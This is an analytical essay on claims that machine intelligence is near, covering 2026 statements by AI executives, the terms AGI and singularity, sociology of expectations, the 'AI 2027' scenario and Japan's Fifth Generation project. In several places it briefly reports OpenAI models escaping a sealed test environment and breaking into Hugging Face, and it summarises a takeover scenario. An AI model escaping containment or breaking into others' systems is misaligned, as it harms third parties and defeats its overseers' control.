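# Imagined futures and hype in claims that machine intelligence is about to arrive

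## Claims that machine intelligence is near, and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Since about 1950, researchers, company founders and writers have claimed that such a machine is close. Investors and governments act on these claims, forecasters try to score them, and critics often dismiss them as hype, meaning promotion that raises expectations above what the evidence at the time supports. The debate intensified in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies began to describe AGI's arrival in the present tense.

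### What company leaders said in 2026

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had been achieved. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him how many years it would take to build an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. An agent might make a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and the business might fold soon after. Huang later put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent. He was therefore describing a lucky, short-lived success, and he named no company that fitted even that description. He has also played down the importance of AGI itself, according to TechRadar's *Jensen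 Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*.

Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, responded to Huang's claim in an April 1 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said that the claim was debatable and that today's systems are "jagged", far better than people at some tasks and unable to do some very basic ones. He thought that drawing the line was more a matter of feel than of science. "So you're not there yet," said Kantrowitz. "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there," Brockman replied. R&D World (2026) took the figure as his estimate of how close the world is to AGI, but he may have meant how close he was to agreeing with Huang. Either way, the number isn't based on any scale. He then predicted more specifically that AGI would come "within the next couple of years", still jagged, but able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a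 computer.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed the keynote of Google's developer conference in May by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". Hassabis and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*. Hassabis explained afterwards that, in his interpretation, the singularity "means the era that we're in". This fits poorly with "foothills", which suggests that the singularity is still to come. In June he said, in a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) wrote up, that ten years from now people will realise they were standing in the foothills. According to an Axios report that Parekh (2026) quotes in *AI*, he has called today's AI agents a "practice run" for AGI, which he still places in the future.

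Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, went further on a podcast of July 25, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026) quote and dispute the remark in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped their sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X under a post about recent advances, including the break-in, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Both men had made similar claims before. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's promises, traces Musk's version to January and something like it to 2017 in his rebuttal to the July remarks, *Sorry,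 Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity," Altman called humanity close to building digital superintelligence and expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, with useful robots perhaps following in 2027 (Fortune, 2025).

Altman's tone was different at the end of 2026. On November 30 he wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In an essay published the same day, he and Brockman pledged that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). The pledge implies that OpenAI has not already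 built it. A day later Altman told an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that progress would speed up again in 2027 (Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). By Altman's account, then, humanity has been in the singularity since July at the latest, and superintelligence is still to come. These claims are consistent only if "the singularity" means a period of time rather than a machine.

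### What the words mean

AGI has no agreed definition, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* when Huang made his claim, so it matters whose definition is being used. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, mean AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and they say they have nothing very precise in mind. Expert surveys often ask instead about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a much harder test, because machines would fail it if humans were still better or cheaper at a single task.

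A superintelligence is a machine far better than any person at nearly all intellectual work. A timeline is a predicted date, or range of dates, for the arrival of superintelligence or another form of machine intelligence. Someone with "short timelines" expects it soon.

The idea of an intelligence explosion links AGI to superintelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, in a passage that Marcus quotes. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every person at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon lie far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument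 starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone and includes no date for that machine. The argument also assumes that each round of design yields enough improvement to keep the next one going. People in the field call the start of such self-improvement "takeoff", and they argue over whether it would be slow or fast. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the world is in the early phase of takeoff, though he also used the word for AI's growing effect on the economy.

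"Singularity" is the hardest of these terms to define. It most often means a supposed point after which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or follow events. The image, taken from mathematics and physics, is of a curve of progress that bends upward until it is nearly vertical. Fisher and Severini find the idea as early as 1904, when the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. He later expected progress to look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have used the word in conversation, in the 1950s or before, for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge published the idea in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later tied it to a merger of human and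 machine intelligence. By 2013, one survey of the literature listed nine overlapping theories of what the singularity is.

Marcus considered several of these meanings and found that none fits 2026. People can still switch the systems off, people have not merged with computers, and no machine has far surpassed the human intellect. He is right about those meanings, and the Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence against him. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were pursuing a task humans had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. An agent could also do everything these models did without having improved itself.

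Two of Marcus's other points are less convincing. He says that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined "singularity", but Hassabis had offered a definition in May. (If the word means the era we are in, though, the claim that we are in it is trivially true.) Marcus also cites firms that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired. This is evidence against the view that AI can already do most jobs, but it has little bearing on whether AI is speeding up its own development, which is what Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean.

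### What the systems already do

People disagree about where AI systems are going and how soon, not about whether they work. Albergotti reports that Google showed its coding product Antigravity 2.0 building an operating system on its own for less than $1,000. Brockman says that an OpenAI model took 12 hours to solve a physics problem that a researcher had been working on for some time. These are the companies' own accounts, but no company would make up a report that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The systems' gaps are just as clear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares using current systems to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the systems do not keep learning. Marcus counts at most two successes among ten expert-level feats he once listed for a bet.

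### A date, an arrival or a process

Some of the 2026 claims give a date for the arrival of machine intelligence, some say it has already arrived, and some say that a process has begun. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

In April 2026, Brockman gave a loose date: the "next couple of years." Until about 2028, the evidence for his claim has to be indirect: how fast capabilities are growing, whether whatever drives the growth will last, and how well people in his position have predicted before. After that, a test can decide, provided that someone fixed it in advance as what forecasters call a resolution criterion. Brockman came closer to stating one than most executives do, with his minimum standard of almost any intellectual task on a computer, but "almost any" could allow 10 or 100 failures in a thousand tasks, and people will disagree about which.

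A claim that machine intelligence has arrived requires a definition and a machine that already meets it, not just a trend that points toward one. Fridman gave Huang a definition that would require a company worth over a billion dollars that an AI agent had started, grown and run. Huang gave a reason to think such a company was possible, and remarked that people in China were already sending their agents out to look for work and make money. That would be respectable evidence for a prediction, but not for the claim that "we've achieved" it.

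Hassabis's foothills metaphor is a claim about a process. Claims of this kind are the hardest to check, and his is accurate only if much greater advances follow. Asked what had changed this year, he told Albergotti that agents were starting to work, that coding was starting to work properly, and that AI was accelerating areas of science and mathematics. All of this could be true even if the technology levels off in 2028. Fisher and Severini report that in 2009 Bostrom set two conditions for expecting a "posthuman" future. Present trends in technology have to continue, and superintelligence has to be feasible. Bostrom thought both were likely but not certain. Hassabis's examples offer a little evidence about the trends and almost none about whether superintelligence is feasible.

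A claim of this sort can also become impossible to test. Bostrom likens entering the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing. He may be right, but if so, the fact that life still seems ordinary is not evidence for or against the claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if the transformation is gradual, as Altman describes it, people could treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived. Anyone who says that the process has begun should therefore explain what would have looked different if it had not. Marcus calls Hassabis's wording "safer" than Altman's, and it is safer because it rules out less.

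Altman's own sentence makes better sense as a claim about a process, although it sounds like an announcement of an arrival. In 2025 he described a "gentle singularity", and in November 2026 he described superintelligence as not yet built.

### Three questions inside "is it hype?"

People who ask whether a claim like Brockman's is hype are usually asking several questions, including how the claim affects those who hear it. In a lecture reported by R&D World, Marcus says that society is placing "literally a trillion dollar bet" on the premise that AGI is close. If so, the claim matters a great deal whether or not it is true. But the size of the bet does not show whether AGI is near or far off, although enthusiasts sometimes point to the spending to imply that it is near.

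Marcus says he has heard for a quarter of a century that the known faults would be fixed the next year, with a little more data, and he notes that Musk's promise of AGI by 2025 failed. A record of premature predictions is a reason to trust the speaker less, but the next prediction could still be right. Marcus's own forecast, that there will be no singularity this decade, should be judged the same way.

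The 2026 statements offer little support for their claims. Brockman's main reason is that OpenAI has "line of sight" to much better models. He is in a position to know what OpenAI is developing, which gives his claim some weight, but outsiders cannot inspect it and he has a product to sell. The claim also depends heavily on nontechnical questions. Fisher and Severini argue that the two sides differ mostly over whether intelligence needs a biological body, what span of time a prediction may sensibly cover, and what shape technological change takes over the long run. They think the heavier burden of proof falls on those who call the transformation inevitable rather than likely.

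Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligence would come partly because the gains from building it were so great that people would do anything to be first. If he was right, the belief that it is near starts a race to build it, and the race makes it arrive sooner. The claim's effect on people then becomes one reason to believe the claim. But racing helps only if people know how to build superintelligence, however strongly they believe it is near.

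## What an imagined future is

Vinge's race would start from a belief that nobody could yet check. People act on such beliefs all the time, in business as much as in AI, and the sociologist Jens Beckert set out to explain how in *Imagined Futures* (2011). He defines an imagined future as a picture of a coming state of the world, with some idea of what will bring it about, that people act on now. *The power of expectations* (Beckert, 2019) retells the argument for general readers and gives the discussions about artificial intelligence at the time as an example.

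### Acting as if the story were true

Beckert argues against the economic theory of rational expectations, which holds that people use all the available information and make only random errors, so their predictions are right on average. Beckert thinks this fails for anything new, because nobody can know in advance what researchers will discover, whether a design will work or whether anyone will buy the result. Much also depends on other people, who are guessing too and who behave differently when someone is watching. Economists speak of risk when people know the odds, as a casino does, and of uncertainty when they don't, as with the backers of a new technology. Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about such matters, in a passage that Beckert puts at the head of his 2011 paper.

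The backers still have to decide, because a company that waits until it knows whether a machine will work is choosing not to build it for now.

According to Beckert, people settle on a story about the future and act as if it were true, using the story in place of a calculation. He compares this to reading a novel, where the reader knows that the events never happened but goes along with them anyway. An investor does something similar when reading a start-up's business plan, which contains sales figures for a product that the founders still need money to create. Beckert points out that the comparison has limits. Unlike novelists, who are open about writing fiction, founders present their figures as serious expectations. Investors also revise their stories to fit new facts, which nobody does with a novel.

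For this purpose, the story has to be plausible but need not be accurate. Coherence, true facts and numbers all make it more plausible. Beckert calls calculations made under uncertainty "tranquilizers" for people who have to act without knowing, though he accepts that investors also use them to find out where a story is wrong. One of his cases is Geny Piotti's study of German firms that moved production to China in the mid-2000s. The managers she interviewed had often known little about what the move would involve. The press and the chambers of commerce had talked up the opportunity, some managers likened it to the American gold rush, and many of the moves lost money. The study is good evidence that people can follow an attractive story instead of checking it carefully, but weaker evidence that checking was impossible, since better-informed managers might have foreseen the losses.

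Beckert calls these beliefs "fictional expectations" because there are no facts about the future yet for them to match. One of his examples is the investor Jim Rogers, who was predicting in October 2010 that gold would rise to $2,000. Beckert uses the prediction to show that a story could move money even though Rogers could foresee the market no better than anyone else. Gold passed $2,000 in 2020, so a fictional expectation can still come true. Calling AGI a fictional expectation therefore doesn't imply that it will or won't arrive.

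Beckert himself gets this point wrong in a footnote, where he says that economic forecasts are "necessarily wrong because the future cannot be foreseen". A forecast can turn out right even when nobody could have foreseen the outcome, just as people guess about half of coin tosses correctly.

### What expectations do, and how they fail

An imagined future lets people act when they would otherwise freeze, and it helps them coordinate. Beckert cites Guido Möllering's study of a workshop where competing semiconductor firms compared their expectations about the next generation of chip-making, including which problems mattered most, which technologies looked promising, and how long each step would take. Each firm could then choose its research with some idea of what the others would do. Imagined futures also help produce new things, because an invention exists at first only in somebody's head,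 and a good enough promise can protect an odd idea from disbelief until someone has tried it. Expectations also attract money and talent. Anticipation is pleasant in itself, which helps explain why people commit to projects that are unlikely to succeed.

Imagined futures also give power to whoever shapes them. Beckert counts control over a society's visions of the future among the most important tools of power. He complains that a handful of people in Silicon Valley are promoting visions that contain a whole model of society, which the public hardly gets to debate.

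Beckert notes that an investor can act on a story she privately rejects, as long as she thinks the rest of the market accepts it. So the amount of money invested in AI is a poor guide to how many investors expect AGI.

If belief keeps investment going, losing it can bring on a crisis. In Beckert's account, people more often lose belief because they reinterpret familiar information than because they learn a new fact. His 2011 paper gives the example of Thailand's financial trouble in 1997, which investors took as a sign of what might happen elsewhere in Asia, although the economies differed a great deal. They pulled their money out of countries such as Korea and so created the difficulties they had feared. His other well-known example, the blood-testing company Theranos, doesn't fit this pattern, because there investors did learn a new fact. They valued the company at nine billion dollars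 until a journalist found out that its founder had deceived them about the technology. A crash in AI shares would therefore be evidence about the technology if it began with a discovery like the one at Theranos, but mainly about investors if it spread like the crisis of 1997.

The case of Theranos also shows the theory's most serious weakness, which is that it fits everything. Besides start-ups, Beckert finds fictional expectations in bank notes, government debt, lottery tickets, holiday brochures and the hopes of a doctoral student who pictures herself as a professor. A sound investment rests on a fictional expectation just as a fraud does, so the label can't help anyone tell them apart. Beckert would probably not mind, because he says he wants to explain how people act in an unpredictable world, not to predict it better. But it means that critics of AI can't discredit a forecast just by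 calling it a fictional expectation.

His examples also mix two kinds of belief. A bank note has value only because people expect others to accept it. But belief alone can't create AGI, just as it can't win Vinge's race, because somebody has to know how to build it.

### Forecasts, plans and other relatives

A forecast in the strict sense comes with a probability and a test. It is still an imagined future by Beckert's definition, since people act on it before they can check it. Many statements that sound like forecasts have neither a probability nor a test. Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" and added that it might take longer. Counting from the essay's publication in September, two thousand days ends in early 2030 and nine thousand in 2049. Because he added that it might take longer, no date would prove him wrong.

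A plan is a statement of what the speaker intends to do, so a company can abandon its plan to build a data centre without having been mistaken about anything. Science fiction differs in that its writers don't ask anyone to act on it, though readers sometimes do. Beckert mentions the suicides that followed Goethe's *Werther*.

The best known of several related terms from scholars of science and technology is Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's "sociotechnical imaginary". They define sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted in Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary*, 2026). These visions rest on a shared understanding of the kind of society that science and technology could bring about and that would in turn support science and technology. Jasanoff and Kim mostly had states in mind, such as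 South Korea with its nuclear programme. Their definition is much narrower than Beckert's definition of an imagined future. One founder's hunch is an imagined future but not a sociotechnical imaginary, because no institution supports it. A widely shared fear isn't a sociotechnical imaginary either, because nobody desires the future it describes.

Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for a future described by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to define what is possible and what is worth wanting. It may become an imaginary if the rest of society takes it up.

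Unlike the other terms, "sociotechnical fiction" implies a judgement. In the Speculative Friction interview *Hype as Governance*, the sociologist Andreu Belsunces applies it to claims that lack firm evidence but that people take as objective because they hear them from scientists and engineers. One of his examples is AGI. Another is Worldcoin, a digital identity and cryptocurrency project whose founders justified their device by predicting that AI agents would steal people's identities online. Belsunces is right that a white paper can lend a guess more authority than it deserves. But he also says that most existential risks from AI are "still hypothetical and therefore fictional", and by that rule the next pandemic and the sea level in 2100 are fictional too. A hypothetical risk can have strong evidence behind it or none, and his term doesn't distinguish the two. Hypothetical risks can also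 become real, as happened recently when AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

### Two essays from 2024

In his essay of about a thousand words, Altman promises "massive prosperity" and expects that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics will eventually become commonplace. He argues that deep learning worked, that it got predictably better with scale, and that people put more and more resources into it. From this he concludes that "we will solve the remaining problems", but past improvement can't support a conclusion that strong.

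The other essay is *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It appeared a few weeks later and is roughly ten times as long. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says that it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He assumes, without arguing for it, that it will come reasonably soon, and asks what would happen in the five to ten years after that.

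Amodei comes close to describing his own essay in Beckert's terms. He calls its contents guesses, hopes to capture the flavour of what will happen "even if most details end up being wrong", and includes the details because he thinks a concrete vision is more useful for discussion than a hedged one. But he also gives reasons for his guesses. He says that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that some could have come much sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to see its use. He infers that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. Biologists can dispute each of these premises now, without waiting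 to see whether his predictions come true.

Barkett finds the same four rhetorical operations in both essays. He calls the first "self-exemption": the author disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei does this when he says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation" and then goes on to predict, in Barkett's summary, doubled lifespans, cures for most mental illness and the permanent triumph of liberal democracy. Some of Amodei's caveats do narrow these claims, though Barkett thinks none do. Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, because experiments take time, data run short, some systems are chaotic, and law and physics both set limits. Altman never disowns the role of prophet, and the sentence Barkett cites as an example of him doing so only admits that there will be risks.

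Barkett uses "teleological naturalization" to mean presenting AGI as the next step that history was always going to take. Altman's progression from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age" is a good example. Barkett also criticizes the words "deep learning worked", which he thinks hide the decisions and money behind the result. But in the next line Altman adds that "we dedicated increasing resources to it", and he later warns that without enough infrastructure AI will become something that wars get fought over. Barkett's evidence from Amodei is a passage about humanity's drift towards democracy, which isn't about the arrival of AI. The opening of the essay would have been better evidence, because Amodei writes there that the basic development of the technology "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything.

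The third operation, "qualified acknowledgment", consists of conceding a risk and then making it part of the optimistic story. This describes Altman well. In a single sentence, he grants that AI can cause a significant change in labour markets and says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". The description is less fair to Amodei, who said that he was describing a world in which everything goes right. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he published a sequel in January 2026 about what could go wrong, which he believes governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate. His essay on the benefits is therefore a poor measure of how much weight he gives to the dangers.

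The last feature is "implicit indispensability", in which the author describes a future that nobody could reach without his firm but barely mentions the firm. Altman never names OpenAI, and his "we" does shift as Barkett says, from all of humanity to whoever was paying for the computers. But this is an argument from silence, and Altman could hardly have avoided the charge. If he had praised OpenAI, that would have been self-promotion, and because he didn't, he is read as implying that the world can't do without it. Amodei says outright that it is dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world.

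The texts support part of Barkett's reading. Both men write as though the technology will keep advancing, and Altman in particular dismisses obstacles. Barkett's larger claim is that their firms' position pushes them towards this rhetoric, since rivals would otherwise have tried to sound different. Two essays can't establish that. Amodei had time to read Altman's essay before publishing his own, and Barkett admits that he has no comparison case. The obvious one would be an optimistic essay by the head of a fusion or gene-therapy company. If the same four operations appeared there, they would be features of the genre rather than of writing about AGI.

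Barkett also argues that visions like these make other futures harder to imagine. He concedes that a close reading can't show how an audience responds, and the first responses to Altman's essay varied. Chris McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a victory lap, perhaps a premature one, and that TechCrunch called it speculative. McKay admired its conviction but objected that the promised prosperity would not reach many people. M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether Altman had written it to help close a funding round. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) set it against an industry-wide argument over whether AI could deliver on its promises at all. These responses all come from professional commentators. Rereading the essay can't show what investors and officials made of it, or did because of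 it.

### "AI 2027"

The scenario "AI 2027" is a harder case, because it is both a story and a set of forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until, in 2027, they far surpass the people who built them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the developers slow down and keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the story alongside probability estimates of when such systems would appear and how fast they would improve.

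Beckert's notion is broad enough to cover both the story and the estimates. Jasanoff and Kim's term doesn't fit, since it refers to desirable futures and almost everyone dies in this one. "Vanguard vision" fits only loosely, because the authors were not building the technology they described.

Telling it as a story helps a sceptical reader find the exact step she doesn't believe, because the authors had to say what happens next at every point. But detail also makes a story less likely even as it makes it more convincing, because every added event is one more thing that has to happen. A story also needs a single date, while a forecast can give a range. The authors' own median estimates were somewhat later than 2027, so if the real world falls a year or two behind OpenBrain, their forecasts may still be right even though the story was wrong.

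Beckert would object to grading either of them. In the same footnote on economic forecasts, he says it is a "categorical mistake" to blame forecasts afterwards for being wrong, since their purpose was to give people reasons to act. He has a point about any single forecast, because an event given a 30% chance can fail to happen without the forecast being wrong. But many forecasts can be checked together. Events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, and if they happen once in ten, the forecaster is overconfident, whatever the forecasts were for. "AI 2027" contains enough dated claims for people to start counting how many came true, and they have.

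## How expectations attract money, people and policy

Beckert explains why people act on stories about the future, but not how one researcher's hope leads to government funding. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of technology, described this process in the 1990s, using membrane technology as their main example.

### From promise to requirement

A membrane is a thin film that lets some substances through and holds others back. By the 1960s chemists could make membranes that removed salt from seawater, and other specialists used membranes to clean the blood of kidney patients. These groups had little contact with one another until some of their members began to speak of "membrane technology" as a single field with a great future.

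The process starts when somebody makes a promise, such as that membranes will separate liquids more cheaply than distillation because nothing has to boil. Once the promise is public, other people have to take a position on it. A research manager at a chemical company may doubt it, but if she ignores it and a competitor doesn't, she will have to explain why. Those who take it up work out what has to happen for it to come true, such as making films that clog less and last longer. They now share an agenda, and the promise starts to become a requirement. Researchers are now expected to make membranes that last for years, and a laboratory that can't has missed a target. Funders then set aside money to meet the requirement, which protects the researchers from having to show a profit yet. Membrane researchers had their own journal from 1976, and in the 1980s the Dutch government paid for a national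 programme. Van Lente found similar protection on a smaller scale at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations shaped one project's research agenda and protected it.

The French sociologist Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, adds a last step, from requirement to necessity, after which people stop seeing alternatives. In the 1980s, he reports, molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops were eager to present ordinary plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Once a technology seems necessary, opposing it looks immoral. When activists in France opposed a modified maize that produced an enzyme for treating cystic fibrosis, promoters accused them of keeping treatment from children with the disease. The treatment, it later turned out, could be made in other ways. Joly and Le Renard (2021) likewise describe promises as devices that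 make a new technology appear necessary and line up many people's expectations behind it.

Funding one technology over others is a hard choice to reverse. The funded technology improves with use, suppliers and customers adapt to it, and alternatives that got no early funding die out. If this has happened in AI, today's large neural networks lack a strong rival partly because of where the money went, and the lack of one is only weak evidence that no rival could work.

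Van Lente and Rip studied a field that succeeded, since most new desalination plants now use membranes. That makes it hard to tell how much the promise contributed. A membrane that removes salt from seawater would probably have attracted some money even without the promise.

Scholars call a statement about the future "performative" if it changes what happens, for example by drawing in money or people. Nerlich (2017) points out in *Promises, promises, promises* that the philosopher J. L. Austin used the word differently. For Austin, "I promise to feed the cat" is performative because saying it creates an obligation. In the sociology of expectations, a "promise" is usually just a technology's supposed potential, and no one has to have promised anything. Nerlich noticed the difference in a Twitter argument about geoengineering. The scientist David Keith had described it as cheap and technically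 easy. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, read this as a promise, and Keith wasn't sure what he was supposed to have promised. The difference matters when a prediction fails. If there is no AGI by 2028, Brockman will have been wrong but won't have broken his word, and OpenAI will still have whatever investment his prediction helped to raise.

### What people in the laboratory believe

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, examined whether people close to a technology are the most sceptical of its promises or the most trusting. They interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into humans. It had seemed close in the early 1990s, and one British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews, most of those hopes had gone. A commercial researcher recalled that people had expected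 grafts to do well once doctors overcame the first violent immune reaction, but other immune barriers remained.

The people interviewed largely agreed about this history but disagreed about what it meant for embryonic stem cells, the next great hope. A kidney surgeon expected stem cells to move quite quickly because growing human cells, unlike putting a pig's kidney into a person, doesn't go against basic biology. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, where scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, expected them to hit the "same brick walls" because people who need money are under pressure to exaggerate. Brown and Michael call remembering old futures "retrospecting prospects" and using those memories to argue about new ones "prospecting retrospects". People also use AI's earlier disappointments to argue about its future, and can treat them as a warning or as problems that researchers have since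 solved.

Both arguments about stem cells were risky. Twenty years later, embryonic stem cells had produced almost no approved treatments, which supports the Roslin researcher's argument. But the researcher also doubted that xenotransplantation would get a second chance, and since 2022 surgeons have put gene-edited pig hearts and kidneys into living patients. Early disappointment in a field was a good guide to its next twenty years, but it did not reliably show whether the technology could ever work.

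Brown and Michael explain who believes what using the "certainty trough", an idea from Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance. The people who produce a piece of knowledge are uncertain about it because they know its weak points. Outsiders and rivals are uncertain too, for other reasons. The most confident people are in between, such as users who depend on the knowledge but never see it being made.

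The heads of AI companies don't seem to fit this pattern, because they are close to the research and still sound confident. Brown and Michael reply that a scientist who is also an entrepreneur becomes a user of her own results and needs them to impress investors. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) provides some support for this in AI, based on interviews with 25 specialists in Britain, mostly before the current boom. They worried that hype would lead people to expect or fear more than they could deliver, and many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funding. But the two-roles explanation can account for a cautious scientist and a boastful one equally well. A better test would compare what the same people tell their colleagues with what they tell investors. If Brockman gives both groups the same dates, he isn't adjusting his forecast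 to impress investors, though it may still be wrong.

Entrepreneurs also lose less than others when they are wrong. Brown and Michael observe that a founder can profit from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether the technology works, while the later losses fall mostly on investors, patients and the public.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and its rivals

In the early 1980s, Japan's promise of thinking machines led other governments to spend hundreds of millions. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and opened an institute for it in April 1982. The name came from counting generations of hardware, starting with vacuum tubes, and the fifth was supposed to be a computer that could reason. The planners wanted to build machines within about ten years that could draw conclusions from large stores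 of knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages.

They chose logic programming as the basis. A programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. To make this fast, they planned to build computers with many processors working at once, capable of between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second. Existing machines could perform at most about 100,000.

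Other countries responded. British officials returned from Tokyo alarmed, and a government committee under John Alvey recommended a national programme in 1982. In the United States, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the country could lose its lead in computing. American companies set up a joint research company, MCC, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked Congress for a large programme of its own.

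| Programme | Years | Money | Aims | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | Over $400 million | Parallel computers for reasoning, speech and translation | Working parallel computers and new programming languages, with little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | A self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for pilots, battle planning for the navy | Progress in parallel computing, and a vehicle that followed roads slowly but never entered service |
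| MCC (US companies) | 1982–2000 | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Chip packaging, software, computer design, AI | Some useful technology for its members, and no reasoning computer |
| Alvey (UK) | 1983–1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | Chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems, better interfaces | Closer ties between universities and companies, but no recovery of the British computer industry |

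There is good evidence that the Japanese promise caused some of this spending. The foreign programmes came within two years of the Tokyo conference, before the Japanese had built anything that others needed to fear, and the programmes' supporters named Japan as a reason. It wasn't the only reason, because DARPA's managers already wanted a large computing programme and the Japanese threat helped them sell it. They also asked for military equipment rather than a general thinking machine, which fits Galanos's finding that funders of AI have historically cared less about artificial brains than about industrial and military uses.

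When the Japanese project ended, Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times (*'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation*, 1992) that the ministry was offering the software free to anyone who wanted it. The engineers had come close to the lower end of their speed target, but speed was not the main obstacle. Nobody knew how to write down everything that a machine would need to know to follow an ordinary conversation, and a computer that draws inferences faster still can't draw them from facts it doesn't have. Ordinary processors were also improving so quickly that special reasoning machines soon lost their advantage. (The companies that sold expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, ran into some of the same trouble.)

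Belief couldn't overcome these technical limits, just as it couldn't win Vinge's race by itself. The Fifth Generation had believers, money, good engineers and ten years, and it still didn't produce the machine. But the limits came largely from its method, logic programming. Neural networks, which the project hardly used, now hold conversations and translate better than its planners asked for in 1981. The project's failure is therefore strong evidence against logic programming as a route to such machines, but little evidence about whether they were possible.

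### The spending of 2026 and 2027

The sums are now about a thousand times larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. New Left Review's *After AI*, a critical essay from early 2026, cites an expected $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by 2030, or about $1 trillion a year on average. Spending would have to stay very high in 2027 to match that rate, but the estimate is not a commitment, and companies can still cut purchases they haven't yet contracted to make.

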